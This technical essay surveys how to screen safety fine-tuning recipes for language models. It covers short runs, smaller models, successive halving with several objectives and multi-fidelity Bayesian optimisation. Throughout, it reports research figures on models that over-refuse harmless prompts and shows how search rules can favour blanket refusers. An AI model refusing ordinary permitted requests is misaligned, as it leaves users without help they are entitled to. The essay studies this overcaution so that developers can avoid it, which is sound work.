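The refusal rate on harmful prompts nears its ceiling within 10 to 20 steps, after which it can't distinguish one recipe from another. Three models refuse more than 80% of harmless prompts by step 10, after only 320 examples at 32 per step, and both Qwen models do so by step 30.

The Qwen 7B row is the most worrying for screening. At step 10, the model refuses 18.4% of harmless prompts and 92.0% of harmful ones, almost the same as the 18.6% and 92.4% from the best mixture the team found for that model (95% ordinary examples and 5% refusals). The recipe would therefore look respectable in a screen that stopped at step 10, but by step 30 the model refuses harmless and harmful prompts alike. Measuring over-refusal at step 10 wouldn't reveal the problem, because the over-refusal hasn't happened yet.

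### A cap applied too early

Adding ordinary examples can produce the opposite error. Zbib and colleagues also trained the five models on a mix of 70% ordinary examples and 30% refusals. Each cell again shows refusals of harmless prompts, then refusals of harmful prompts, with the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at a given training step) in brackets.

| Model | Checkpoint 50 | Middle checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
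|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 39.9 / 98.2 | 25.2 / 93.7 (100) | 19.5 / 92.4 (200) |
| Fanar 9B | 13.2 / 86.5 | 19.5 / 92.0 (150) | 13.1 / 88.3 (300) |
| Llama 8B | 35.1 / 96.7 | 42.4 / 97.4 (200) | 37.1 / 96.4 (313) |
| Qwen 3B | 24.6 / 93.0 | 36.0 / 95.5 (150) | 35.6 / 96.2 (313) |
| Qwen 7B | 26.1 / 95.3 | 39.8 / 97.7 (200) | 32.6 / 96.7 (313) |

Suppose a developer wants at most 25% over-refusal and applies that cap at checkpoint 50. ALLaM fails at 39.9% and still misses the cap by 0.2 points at checkpoint 100, but by checkpoint 200 it is well under the cap and still refuses more than 92% of harmful prompts. Qwen 3B passes at 24.6% but ends at 35.6%. Applying the cap at checkpoint 50 therefore leads to the wrong decision for two of the five models.

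ALLaM's final over-refusal rate is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, a comparison of mixtures lists its 70/30 run at 28.1% and 94.7%. ALLaM's checkpoints stop at 200, while the Llama and Qwen runs go on to 313, so 19.5% may not be the rate for a finished run. If the final rate is 28.1%, it was correct to drop ALLaM under the cap, though over-refusal still fell by nearly 12 points after checkpoint 50.

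These five models were all trained on one recipe, whereas a screen would compare several recipes on one model. Treating the models as candidate recipes still gives a rough idea of how badly short runs can misrank them. The rank correlation for over-refusal between checkpoint 50 and the last checkpoint is 0.30, and it stays at 0.30 if ALLaM's final figure is 28.1%. ALLaM causes most of the disagreement, and without it the correlation is 0.80.

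Over-refusal may rise and then fall because a model first learns to refuse and only later learns when not to. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through safety fine-tuning and found that refusal spreads early from harmful prompts to others that the model represents similarly. The probability of refusing an entirely normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle phases. But *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the later stage may not arrive. In three models, it estimated whether training on harmful examples pulled harmless prompts towards refusal strongly enough to outweigh everything else. This was true for 70.3% to 83.7% of the over-refused prompts tested, with no systematic decline over five passes through the data. A developer therefore can't assume that a recipe with high early over-refusal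 will or won't recover.

### Smaller models

Few published studies compare how safety recipes rank in low-compute runs and in full runs on both harmful compliance and over-refusal. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that most studies of safety and model size cover only two to five sizes or mix model families, and that these studies define safety differently. Two papers report enough results to calculate some correlations.

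The first is again by Zbib and colleagues, who trained each model on three mixtures (5%, 10% and 20% refusals) with four differently ordered training files, making 12 runs per model. In their figures, the correlation between Qwen 3B and Qwen 7B is 0.86 for over-refusal and 0.84 for refusals of harmful prompts. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the share of refusals in the data, which pushes both models the same way. File order made no reliable difference. Over-refusal in Qwen 3B has a correlation of 0.89 with over-refusal in Llama 8B but only 0.22 with over-refusal in ALLaM, so a small model from another family may or may not be a usable stand-in.

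In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on the same set of recipes. For each model, they collected jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to stop a model from refusing) that sometimes worked, and paired them with safe responses the model had also given. One recipe used the half that worked most often, and another used a random half. Mixed versions added an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The harmful compliance and over-refusal figures below come from WildJailbreak, where the over-refusal prompts are also harmless lookalikes.

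| Training data | Harmful compliance, 3B (%) | Harmful compliance, 8B (%) | Over-refusal, 3B (%) | Over-refusal, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts only | 11.8 | 12.8 | 17.6 | 32.4 |
| Ordinary prompts only, longer run | 15.7 | 13.6 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| Hardest jailbreaks | 1.1 | 2.1 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Random jailbreaks | 0.9 | 3.1 | 91.4 | 78.6 |
| Hardest jailbreaks, mixed | 3.4 | 5.1 | 66.2 | 49.0 |
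| Random jailbreaks, mixed | 6.8 | 7.9 | 52.4 | 30.0 |

Across the six recipes, results on the 3B and 8B models correlate at 0.94 for harmful compliance and 0.77 for over-refusal. The rates themselves agree much less well. The random mixed recipe refuses 52.4% of the harmless lookalikes on the 3B model and 30.0% on the 8B model. With a 40% cap on over-refusal, this recipe would pass a screen on the 8B model, but a screen on the 3B model would discard all four recipes that contain any safety data and keep the two that contain none.

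Results outside safety are more plentiful and more mixed. *Olmix* (2026) found that models with 30 million parameters ranked pre-training data mixtures much as models with 1 billion did, with a correlation of about 0.90. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, tuned settings on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before using them on a 7-billion-parameter one. To check the transfer, they trained both models with five random settings on school maths and got ρ = 0.90 and τ = 0.80. As in the invented example, that means exactly one neighbouring pair swapped places, and five of the 120 possible orders would agree at least that well by luck. They also report a systematic failure: high learning rates that looked promising on the small model could make the large one overfit. (Some searches learn the relation between sizes as they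 go, as ADMIRE-BayesOpt does for data mixtures.)

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that the learning rate matters when they compared 23 pre-training datasets in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* They tuned the large models separately for each dataset, as a real training team would. When small models were trained at the usual learning rates, their ranking of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the large models' ranking, and a slight increase in the rate could reverse which of two datasets did better. With learning rates 10 to 100 times smaller, the correlation rose above 0.92. I would hesitate to use such low rates to screen safety recipes.

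A tiny learning rate also slows the spread of refusals, so a refusal-only recipe might look as harmless as Qwen 7B did at step 10.

### Less data and adapters

Cutting the dataset is risky because a model can learn to refuse from very little data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse, but that the model over-refused significantly because all ten were harmful prompts. Both a small sample and any later enlargement therefore have to keep the full mixture's proportions. Menezes and colleagues expanded the refusal examples for version 2 of Manacá without adding ordinary data, and the model then refused half of the harmless requests.

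Adapters save memory and time, but screening with them can hide losses in helpfulness. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, avoids the loss of reasoning ability that full safety fine-tuning can cause. That is a good reason to use an adapter in the final model, but if the final run will update all the weights, a screen with adapters may overstate how helpful the result will be. The learning rate also doesn't carry over from LoRA to full fine-tuning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) used a rate ten times higher for LoRA, because high rates made fully fine-tuned models forget earlier abilities and low rates made LoRA learn slowly.

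### Training metrics are not a rung

The cheapest possible rung would rank recipes on numbers that training produces anyway, before the model has answered a single test question. Menezes and colleagues show how badly this can go. They tried DPO three times across two generations of Manacá, and it never got the model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the preferred response in each pair was a refusal and the worse one was harmful help that the model itself had written. DPO assigns each response an implicit reward,

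reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before training),

and the *reward margin* is the preferred response's reward minus the other's. A first round of 24 steps barely moved the margin, to about 0.006. A second, with 153 steps and twice the learning rate, raised it to 1.03, and the model favoured the refusal in nearly every training pair. It then refused 0 of 16 harmful requests that were not in the training data.

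With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means that training multiplied the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer by e^10.3, or roughly 30,000, for a typical pair. Menezes and colleagues' explanation is that DPO scores two fixed texts, and at each point in a text the model is given the earlier words of that text. In use, the model has to choose the first word itself. If that word still begins a compliant answer, the increased probability of the rest of the refusal has no effect.

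Training metrics are still useful for spotting broken runs. Chen, Xiao and colleagues stop a trial if its reward stays at zero or falls sharply for five steps in a row, or if the model drifts too quickly from its starting point. Rules like these can justify dropping a recipe, but promoting one requires checking generated answers. In the Manacá run, 16 answers were enough to reveal the problem.

When a recipe has several training stages, scores from an early stage can also mislead. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that the models with the best scores after supervised fine-tuning were usually not the best after reinforcement learning. More passes through the fine-tuning data kept improving the early score but reduced how much reinforcement learning could add. Loss on held-out examples predicted final performance better than the early score did.

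### Longer first rungs, extrapolation and looser caps

Training for longer before dropping any recipes can make the screen more reliable. Chwa, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines*, tested this on medical question answering, with recipes that combined supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They stopped trial runs 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through fine-tuning and used a learned predictor to estimate the final result. The recipes they chose scored 0.561, 0.594 and 0.585 respectively, so training to the halfway point helped but going further didn't. The predictor's rank correlation was only about 0.71. It ranked the best recipe first for one dataset in ten and in its top ten for just under half, which is a reason to promote more than a handful of recipes.

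If the developer resumes saved models in the 27-recipe search described earlier, starting each recipe with 3 units of training instead of 1 raises the total from 81 units to 189. Three recipes then reach the full budget instead of one, and the total is still about a quarter of the 729 units needed to train every recipe in full.

Extrapolation means keeping the runs short and estimating where each curve will end. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, trained a neural network to predict the result at 1,000 steps from the first 100. The network needs some complete runs to learn from. With a budget of 50,000 steps, a developer could do 50 full runs, or 20 full runs followed by 300 short ones. The researchers warn that methods which assume steady improvement fail when a poor data mixture makes a model worse as training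 goes on. Over-refusal can also break that assumption, since it rose and then fell in four of the five 70/30 runs above. A predictor would need to be trained on complete curves of this kind before its forecasts of them could be trusted, and few safety teams will want to do 20 full runs first.

Loosening the early cap takes less compute than lengthening the first rung. ALLaM's over-refusal fell by about 20 points after checkpoint 50, so a developer who wants at most 25% over-refusal at the end could allow 45% at that checkpoint and tighten the cap on later rungs. This keeps all five 70/30 runs, including three that will fail later, and still removes every refusal-only run by step 30. A looser cap doesn't catch a recipe that looks better early than late, such as refusal-only training on Qwen 7B at step 10. That requires a longer first rung, so the two remedies work best together.

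How long the short runs should be, and how loose the early cap on over-refusal should be, depends on the model. A developer can find out by training three or four deliberately different recipes in full, including one that is refusal-only, and testing saved copies along the way. The first screening point should come after the refusal-only recipe has collapsed. The largest drop in over-refusal after that point among the other recipes shows roughly how much looser the early cap should be than the final one.

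## Successive halving with several objectives

At each rung, successive halving keeps the best recipes, usually the top third. This is trivial with one score, but with several there is usually no single order. Recipe C, for example, gives more harmful help than recipe B but refuses far fewer harmless requests. The search therefore needs a rule for turning several scores into a ranking. The best-known rules favour recipes that differ as much as possible from one another, so they can favour a recipe whose model refuses everything, because it differs greatly from the rest.

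### Workers, rungs and promotions

Schmucker and colleagues introduced multi-objective asynchronous successive halving, or MOASHA, in 2021. It builds on ASHA, the asynchronous form of successive halving. *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors*, whose own search method uses MOASHA as its first stage, sets out the procedure:

1. When a worker (a machine that can train one recipe) becomes free, the scheduler starts with the highest rung that still has a rung above it.
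2. It ranks every recipe with results on that rung and takes the top 1/η, rounded down.
3. If one of these recipes has not moved up yet, the worker trains it with η times the budget.
4. Otherwise the scheduler tries the next rung down. If no rung has a candidate, the worker trains a new random recipe on the smallest budget.
5. When the training ends, the scheduler records all of the recipe's scores on that rung.

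Only the ranking in step 2 differs from ordinary ASHA. The rungs have no fixed size and grow as results arrive, so with η = 3 the first promotion can happen after three recipes have finished. This makes the search quick. Li and colleagues calculate that nine machines can produce a fully trained candidate in 13/9 of the time one full run takes, even if every promoted candidate restarts from scratch. However, the earliest promotions are based on comparisons among very few recipes.

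The same ranking step works in Hyperband. In a small example from Li and colleagues, one round of Hyperband starts nine candidates with 1 unit of training, another starts nine with 3 units, and the last gives nine candidates the full 9 units without dropping any. A faulty ranking rule can therefore drop good candidates in the first two rounds but not in the last, which uses the most training.

### Sorting recipes into fronts

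MOASHA ranks recipes in two stages. Both can come from NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with conflicting objectives, which Deb, Pratap and colleagues described in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (2002). The first stage, *non-dominated sorting*, divides the recipes into fronts. Front 1 contains every recipe that no other recipe dominates. Front 2 contains every recipe that is non-dominated once front 1 is removed. The sorting continues until every recipe belongs to a front. The search then fills its places from front 1, moves to front 2 if any places are left, and so on.

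Of the nine invented recipes, A to F form front 1. G, H and I form front 2 because none of them dominates another.

Non-dominated sorting improves on ranking by safety alone, which would have dropped LIS from the eight training datasets that Li, Yu and colleagues compared. Sorting puts LIS and two other datasets in front 1. The full TRIDENT-Core set and the random subset of TRIDENT-Edge looked good on safety alone, but they drop to front 2 because the full TRIDENT-Edge set is better than either of them on both measures.

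In the invented example, however, sorting alone does not determine which recipes advance. With η = 3, only three of the nine recipes can advance, but front 1 contains six. The search needs a second stage to choose among recipes that do not dominate each other.

### Crowding distance

NSGA-II chooses within a front by *crowding distance*, which measures how far apart a recipe's neighbours are. Sort the front by one objective. For every recipe except the first and last, take the gap between the recipes on either side of it and divide by the full range of that objective. Do the same for each objective and add up the results:

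crowding distance of x = sum over objectives of (value of next neighbour − value of previous neighbour) / (largest value − smallest value).

The recipes with the smallest and largest value on any objective have a neighbour on only one side. Deb and colleagues give them an infinite distance, so they always come first.

In the invented front, harmful compliance runs from 0 to 30 and over-refusal from 4 to 95. B's neighbours are A and C, so its distance is (5 − 0)/30 + (95 − 22)/91 = 0.97.

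| Recipe | Harmful compliance (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 95 | infinite |
| F | 30 | 4 | infinite |
| B | 2 | 48 | 0.97 |
| E | 16 | 7 | 0.79 |
| C | 5 | 22 | 0.63 |
| D | 9 | 12 | 0.53 |

The three places go to A, which refuses nearly everything; F, which gives harmful help in 30% of cases; and B, which refuses almost half of all harmless requests. C and D, which most developers would probably prefer, come last. They lose because they have close neighbours, since several recipes ended up with fairly low rates of both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

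If the scores stay the same on the next rung, A, F and B compete for one place. A and F both have infinite distance, so which of them is fully trained depends on how the software breaks ties.

The asynchronous version can reach this point even sooner. Suppose A, D and G finish first. None dominates another, and one place is open. A and D are the extremes, so after three results, again only the tie-break decides whether the blanket refuser gets triple the training.

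### The farthest-point rule

The other common choice is the *farthest-point rule*, called EpsNet in the literature. It starts a list with one recipe from the front, then repeatedly adds the recipe whose distance to its nearest neighbour on the list is largest. Distance is the straight-line distance between the recipes' scores.

The rule starts with C. The distances from C, in percentage points, are 73.2 for A, 30.8 for F, 26.2 for B, 18.6 for E and 10.8 for D, so A comes second. F takes third place because it is 30.8 points from the nearest recipe already on the list, farther than any other remaining recipe. The rule therefore keeps C, A and F.

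With three places and these scores, A survives from all six possible starting points, whereas C and D each survive only if the list starts with that recipe. Rescaling both rates to run from 0 to 1 can change which middle recipe survives, but A still always does.

The starting point matters most when only one place is open, because the first recipe on the list then takes it. Salinas, Perrone and colleagues (2021) brought the rule to Hyperband in *A multi-objective perspective on jointly tuning hardware and hyperparameters*, and they start from the recipe that is best on the first objective. The *multiobjective priority* code in Syne Tune, an open-source tuning library, also uses the first objective by default. If a developer puts harmful compliance first, the list starts with A, and three places go to A, F and B, as under crowding distance. When those three then compete for one place, A takes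 it. If the developer puts over-refusal first, F takes it. The final choice can therefore depend on a single objective, the one named first in the settings file.

### Random weights

Before they turned to fronts, Schmucker, Donini and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness*, tried a simpler method in 2020. A weighted sum turns several scores into one:

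score = w × (harmful compliance) + (1 − w) × (over-refusal), with w between 0 and 1.

*A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) uses one such weight to combine accuracy and fairness in a version of Hyperband. Schmucker and colleagues wanted the whole Pareto front, so they drew a separate 100 random sets of weights for each candidate and ranked it by its lowest (best) score.

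This is close to the worst choice for safety recipes. Among 100 random values of w, one is nearly always close to 1 and another close to 0, so every recipe gets a score close to the better of its two rates, and its other rate hardly counts. With a typical draw, A scores 0.9, B 2.5, F 4.3 and C 5.2. D scores 9.0 and comes seventh, behind G, which is worse than C on both measures.

A is much less likely to reach the top three if the developer draws one set of weights for the whole ranking, as Salinas and colleagues did in their comparison. It then gets there only if w is above 0.90, which happens in about 10% of draws. A's chance rises to about 23% if the developer first rescales the two rates to have the same spread. A developer who ranks repeatedly with new weights also gives A several chances.

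Weighted sums have a different weakness, which is the main argument for using fronts. Awad, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *MO-DEHB* that weighted sums can miss non-convex parts of a front. If D refused 18% of harmless requests rather than 12%, no recipe would dominate it, but it would never rank first on a weighted sum. It would beat C only when w is below 0.5 and E only when w is above 0.61. A developer who wanted at most 10% harmful compliance and 20% over-refusal would still choose D, since no other recipe in the example meets both limits.

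The table below shows which three of the original nine recipes each rule promotes. The rule in the second-to-last row ranks the recipes on the front by how much hypervolume each adds to the others.

| Ranking rule | Recipes promoted |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance alone | A, B, C |
| Fronts, then crowding distance | A, F, B |
| Fronts, then farthest point, starting with A | A, F, B |
| Fronts, then farthest point, starting with C | C, A, F |
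| Best of 100 random weightings | A, B, F |
| Fronts, then hypervolume contribution | F, B, C |
| Equal weights (w = 0.5) | D, E, C |

Hypervolume contribution places A last in the front. With the reference point still at 100% on both objectives, A adds 10 to the hypervolume, while F adds 210 and B adds 141. The evolutionary method SMS-EMOA selects this way, and *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* mentions a version of it with successive-halving rungs. Crowding distance puts A first because it doesn't account for how good an extreme recipe is.

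### What the experiments found

Schmucker and colleagues tested their 2021 method on three tasks: architecture search over 15,625 neural networks, tuning language models on Wikitext2 (a collection of Wikipedia text), and predicting from census data in the Adult dataset whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The income classifier had to be both accurate and fair. Rules that used the whole front consistently achieved better hypervolume for the time spent than rules that collapsed the objectives into one weighted score.

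Salinas and colleagues found a similar advantage when they searched for neural networks with low error and short training times, repeating each search 30 times. On one of their benchmarks, ordinary Hyperband, which ranks on error alone, reached an average error of 0.26. Random weights cut the training time by 76% but raised the error to 0.33. Non-dominated sorting with the farthest-point rule kept the error at 0.26 and cut the time by 17%. In that study, the closest equivalent to a model that refuses every request is a network that trains quickly but predicts badly. Random weights moved the search towards such networks, whereas sorting did not. The starting point of the sorted list probably helped, because the list always began with the most accurate network if error was the first objective, as the order of their tables suggests.

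The advantage on Adult nearly disappears under a fixed cap on unfairness. When Schmucker and colleagues looked for the most accurate classifier that met such a cap, nearly all variants of their method had an error between 0.164 and 0.167. The rules with the best hypervolume found better fronts overall, but hardly a better model for a user with that cap.

Their 2020 experiments are consistent with this. They measured unfairness on the Adult dataset as the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes, and capped it at 0.1. Over five runs, Hyperband with random weights found models with 0.168 error for one type of classifier and 0.159 for another. A Bayesian optimiser that was given the cap from the start had practically the same errors, 0.167 and 0.160.

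Searching for the whole front is still useful because the user may later tighten the cap, say from 0.1 to 0.05. The front already contains candidates that meet the new cap, while a search with a built-in cap has to run again. A safety developer might similarly want to choose between 10% and 20% over-refusal after seeing the results, but would not need the option of 95%.

Choosing the other second-stage rule is unlikely to help. Awad and colleagues tested crowding distance and the farthest-point rule in an evolutionary version of Hyperband, running each benchmark ten times. Crowding distance had the better average on seven benchmarks and the farthest-point rule on five, with one tie. (A fourteenth row in their results repeats another row's figures, apparently by mistake.) Nearly all the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

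### Why the extremes keep getting promoted

A recipe with lower harmful compliance than every other is on the Pareto front however badly it does on over-refusal and helpfulness, because any recipe that dominated it would need harmful compliance at least as low. The easiest way to get the lowest rate is to refuse every request, so a large enough random search over safety recipes is likely to put a recipe that produces blanket refusal on the front.

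Only a recipe with the same harmful compliance and less over-refusal can dominate A. A recipe with 0% harmful compliance and 60% over-refusal would do so and replace A as the extreme. That would be some improvement, but the search would then promote a model that refuses 60% of harmless requests.

Rewarding spread makes sense if, as Deb and colleagues assume, nobody can call one member of the front better than another without further information. A user should then get as many different members as possible. An engineer choosing between a cheap bridge and a strong one may lack that information, but a safety developer already knows that a model that refuses 95% of harmless requests is useless, whatever its harmful compliance rate. A cap on over-refusal adds that knowledge to the search if the developer applies it before the sorting.

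A similar problem arises in evolutionary algorithms, where researchers use the term *dominance-resistant solutions* for candidates that are terrible on one objective but so good on another that almost nothing dominates them. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (2025) cites several studies of them, including one on the dilemma between eliminating such solutions and preserving the genuine ends of the front. A general-purpose algorithm faces this dilemma because it can't distinguish a useless extreme from a valuable one. The problem is much milder for safety recipes, since the developer can specify the useless extreme in advance.

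### Adding helpfulness as a third objective

The obvious way to use a helpfulness score is to add it as a third objective. This fixes one problem with the two-objective search, in which the evasive recipe J dominated B through I. With helpfulness included, J no longer dominates any recipe that gives more useful answers, so C and D return to the Pareto front.

However, A and J also stay on the front. No recipe refuses less than J, and adding an objective can't remove a recipe that is already the best on another objective.

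A third objective also makes the sorting itself much less selective. Suppose 27 recipes have independent random scores with no ties, and line them up from lowest to highest harmful compliance. With two objectives, the recipe in position k is on the front only if it has the lowest over-refusal of the first k recipes. The probability of that is 1/k, so the expected size of the front is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/27 ≈ 3.9.

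With three objectives, the recipe in position k is on the full front if it is on the front that the first k recipes form on the two remaining objectives. By the same reasoning, that smaller front has 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k members on average, so the recipe in position k is on it with probability equal to that sum divided by k. Adding these probabilities for all 27 positions gives an average of about 8.4 recipes on the full front.

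With η = 3, nine of the 27 recipes move to the second rung. With two objectives, front 1 fills fewer than half of the nine places, and recipes from later fronts fill the rest. With three objectives, front 1 fills almost all nine. If the scores then stay about the same on the second rung, nearly all nine recipes are still in front 1, so crowding distance or the farthest-point rule determines which three advance.

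Real safety scores are not independent, and the conflict between harmful compliance and over-refusal tends to make Pareto fronts larger. With only two objectives, six of the nine invented recipes are on the front, compared with about 2.8 on average if the scores were independent.

Crowding distance also gets worse because a third objective can give more recipes an infinite distance. On a two-objective front, the best recipe on one measure is the worst on the other, so (ties aside) only two recipes have infinite distance. With three objectives there can be six, and some may have it only because they are the worst on one measure, such as the least helpful recipe on the front. If there are three places and four or more recipes have infinite distance, the tie-break decides all three.

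The farthest-point rule gives the developer slightly more control because listing helpfulness first makes the most helpful recipe the starting point. That recipe answers ordinary requests well, but it may also answer harmful ones.

For the same reason, developers should be careful about making every benchmark a separate objective. Counting two over-refusal tests separately, alongside harmful compliance and helpfulness, makes four objectives. With 27 independent recipes, the expected front has about 13 members, more than the nine places on the next rung. Averaging the two tests into one over-refusal rate brings the expected number back to 8.4.

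## Bayesian optimisation with several objectives and fidelities

Successive halving uses a short run only to decide whether that one recipe continues. If a model trained on data that is 60% refusals refuses almost everything, the scheduler drops that recipe and may draw one with 65% refusals next. Bayesian optimisation would use the first result to predict heavy over-refusal for the 65% recipe too, and could use the compute on a different recipe.

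To screen safety training recipes, Bayesian optimisation needs a surrogate model that predicts harmful compliance, over-refusal and helpfulness instead of a single outcome, and that combines results from short and full training runs. The acquisition function then chooses which recipe to train and for how long.

### Predicting full results from cheap ones

The usual surrogate, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar recipes have similar results and expresses its uncertainty as a standard deviation. A developer fits one Gaussian process each for harmful compliance, over-refusal and helpfulness. The simplest way to include short runs is to treat fidelity as one more setting of the recipe, which Do and Zhang (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, a review of the field, call input augmentation. The surrogate then measures how strongly two trials are related by a product:

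relation = (similarity of the recipes) × (similarity of the fidelities).

A common formula for each factor is exp(−d²/(2l²)), where d is the distance between the two trials and l is a *length scale* that the search fits to the data. A long length scale means that results change slowly with distance, so one trial is informative about distant ones.

Suppose the surrogate expects a recipe to have 30% over-refusal after a short run and also after a full run, with a standard deviation of 10 points each and a correlation of 0.8 between the two. The developer does the short run and measures 20%. Ignoring measurement error, the new prediction for the full run is

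30 + 0.8 × (20 − 30) = 22%, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 6 points.

If the correlation were 0.3, the prediction would be 27% with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, so the short run would have given the surrogate very little information. The surrogate has to estimate this correlation from the trials, so the search needs some full runs as well as short ones.

Do and Zhang also describe surrogates that adjust the cheap result directly. One version is

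full result = a + b × (cheap result) + δ(recipe),

where a and b are constants and δ, the *discrepancy*, is the part of the error that differs from recipe to recipe. For safety recipes, almost everything depends on δ. A short run that understates every recipe's over-refusal by 7 points is easy to correct, but one that understates it by 7 points for some recipes and 70 for others is not.

### Expected hypervolume improvement

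With several objectives, the acquisition function needs a way to say how good a new result would be. The standard answer is the amount of hypervolume it would add to the results so far. Daulton (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization in Adverse Scenarios*, a doctoral thesis, defines *expected hypervolume improvement* (EHVI) as

EHVI(x) = E[HV(Y ∪ {f(x)}) − HV(Y)],

where Y is the set of results so far, f(x) is the unknown result of recipe x, and E is the average over the results that the surrogate considers possible.

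The nine invented recipes have a hypervolume of 9,116 when the reference point is 100% on both objectives. These are the amounts that four possible results of a tenth recipe would add:

| Harmful compliance (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Added hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 100 |
| 0 | 80 | 30 |
| 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 |

A recipe certain to achieve 7% and 14% has an EHVI of 16. A recipe with an even chance of the first result or the last has an EHVI of 50, so the search would try that one first, even though it would gain nothing half the time.

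The recipe in the second row gives no harmful help but refuses 80% of harmless requests. It still adds almost twice as much hypervolume as the useful recipe, which helps with 7% of harmful requests and refuses 14% of harmless ones. EHVI can therefore steer a search towards recipes that refuse many harmless requests unless the developer sets a stricter reference point.

EHVI was long known to be slow to compute. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2020), in *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, made it faster on modern hardware and extended it to choose several trials at once.

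But speed doesn't solve the problem of short runs. EHVI measures improvement over existing results, and a 100-step run can't add a full-length result to that set. A developer could treat the short result as a full-length one, but then a recipe that only looks good early would get credit for it.

### Valuing a short run by what it teaches

Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2023), in *Hypervolume Knowledge Gradient*, avoid this problem by changing what the search counts as a gain. Their acquisition function, HVKG, values a trial by how much it is likely to improve the developer's eventual choice of recipes at full fidelity. For each possible pair of a recipe and a fidelity, the calculation goes as follows:

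1. Draw several possible results of the trial from the surrogate.
2. For each one, update the surrogate as if the result were real.
3. Find the small set of recipes whose predicted full-fidelity results now have the largest hypervolume.
4. Average these hypervolumes, subtract the largest hypervolume under the current predictions, and divide by the cost of the trial.

As a formula,

HVKG(x, s) = (E[best predicted hypervolume after the trial] − best predicted hypervolume now) / cost(x, s),

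where s is the fidelity of the trial and both hypervolumes refer to full fidelity. In the experiments, Daulton used 32 simulated results per trial and sets of ten recipes.

Suppose a full run takes 27 units of compute and would raise the predicted hypervolume by 54 on average, while a short run takes 3 units and would raise it by 15. The expected gain per unit is 2 for the full run and 5 for the short run, so the search chooses the short run. If short runs turn out to be poor predictors of full runs, their expected gain falls towards zero and the search switches to full runs. A recipe that nobody would use can also be worth trying, because its result may change the predictions for similar, better recipes.

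Daulton tested HVKG on four problems with low- and high-fidelity trials, repeating each search 20 times, and found large savings over methods that used only full trials. The problem most like a safety screen simulates a recommender system with 15 settings and two objectives, user engagement and serving cost. Fidelity in this problem is the length of a user trial, and short trials give biased results, much as short training runs do.

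The savings may be smaller for safety training, because half a training run still uses half the compute of a full one. In one of the synthetic problems, the budget a trial uses grows as exp(4.8s), where the fidelity s runs from 0 to 1, so a trial at half fidelity uses about an eleventh of the budget of a full one.

BoTorch, an open-source library for Bayesian optimisation, includes HVKG. The developer has to supply a reference point, the target fidelity and a cost for each kind of trial. The multi-fidelity version does not currently support using intermediate results. If a 300-step run also produces tested checkpoints at steps 100 and 200, the acquisition function does not count them towards the run's value, so it will undervalue long runs somewhat.

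### Trust as an extra objective

An earlier paper, *Leveraging Trust for Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Fidelity Optimization* (Irshad, Karsch and Döpp, 2021), handles fidelity without simulating future results. It adds an objective called *trust*, which increases with fidelity. A short run of a safety recipe might then score 8% on harmful compliance, 18% on over-refusal and 0.1 on trust. The search computes EHVI over all the objectives, including trust, and divides it by the compute the trial needs. Low-fidelity trials usually rank highest at first because they add a lot of hypervolume per unit of compute. Once they have covered the low-trust part of the objective space, only higher-fidelity trials can add much more.

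On synthetic test functions, this method cut the resources needed to find good fronts by up to a factor of ten compared with using only full trials. Choosing the recipe and fidelity together also worked better than choosing the recipe first and then the fidelity. The method is attractive because a developer can build it from existing EHVI software.

The weakness of treating trust as an objective is that a misleading result from a short run keeps counting after a longer run has contradicted it. The Qwen 7B model that Zbib and colleagues trained only on refusals refused 18.4% of harmless prompts at step 10 and 94.9% at step 100. The step-100 result has far worse over-refusal, so it does not dominate the step-10 result, which still contributes to the hypervolume. Daulton criticises the method more generally for seeking the best front over the objectives and trust together, when the developer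 only wants the front at full fidelity. In Daulton's comparison, the method did well on many problems but never better than HVKG.

### Testing one objective at a time

The tests in a safety screen can differ greatly in cost. An attack test may need dozens of attempts per harmful request and a strong judge, whereas an over-refusal test needs one response to each harmless prompt. Buckingham, Rojas Gonzalez and Branke (2023), in *Knowledge Gradient for Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Decoupled Evaluations*, let the search choose which objective to test as well as which recipe. Their rule is

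score = (expected gain from testing recipe x on objective m) / (cost of testing objective m).

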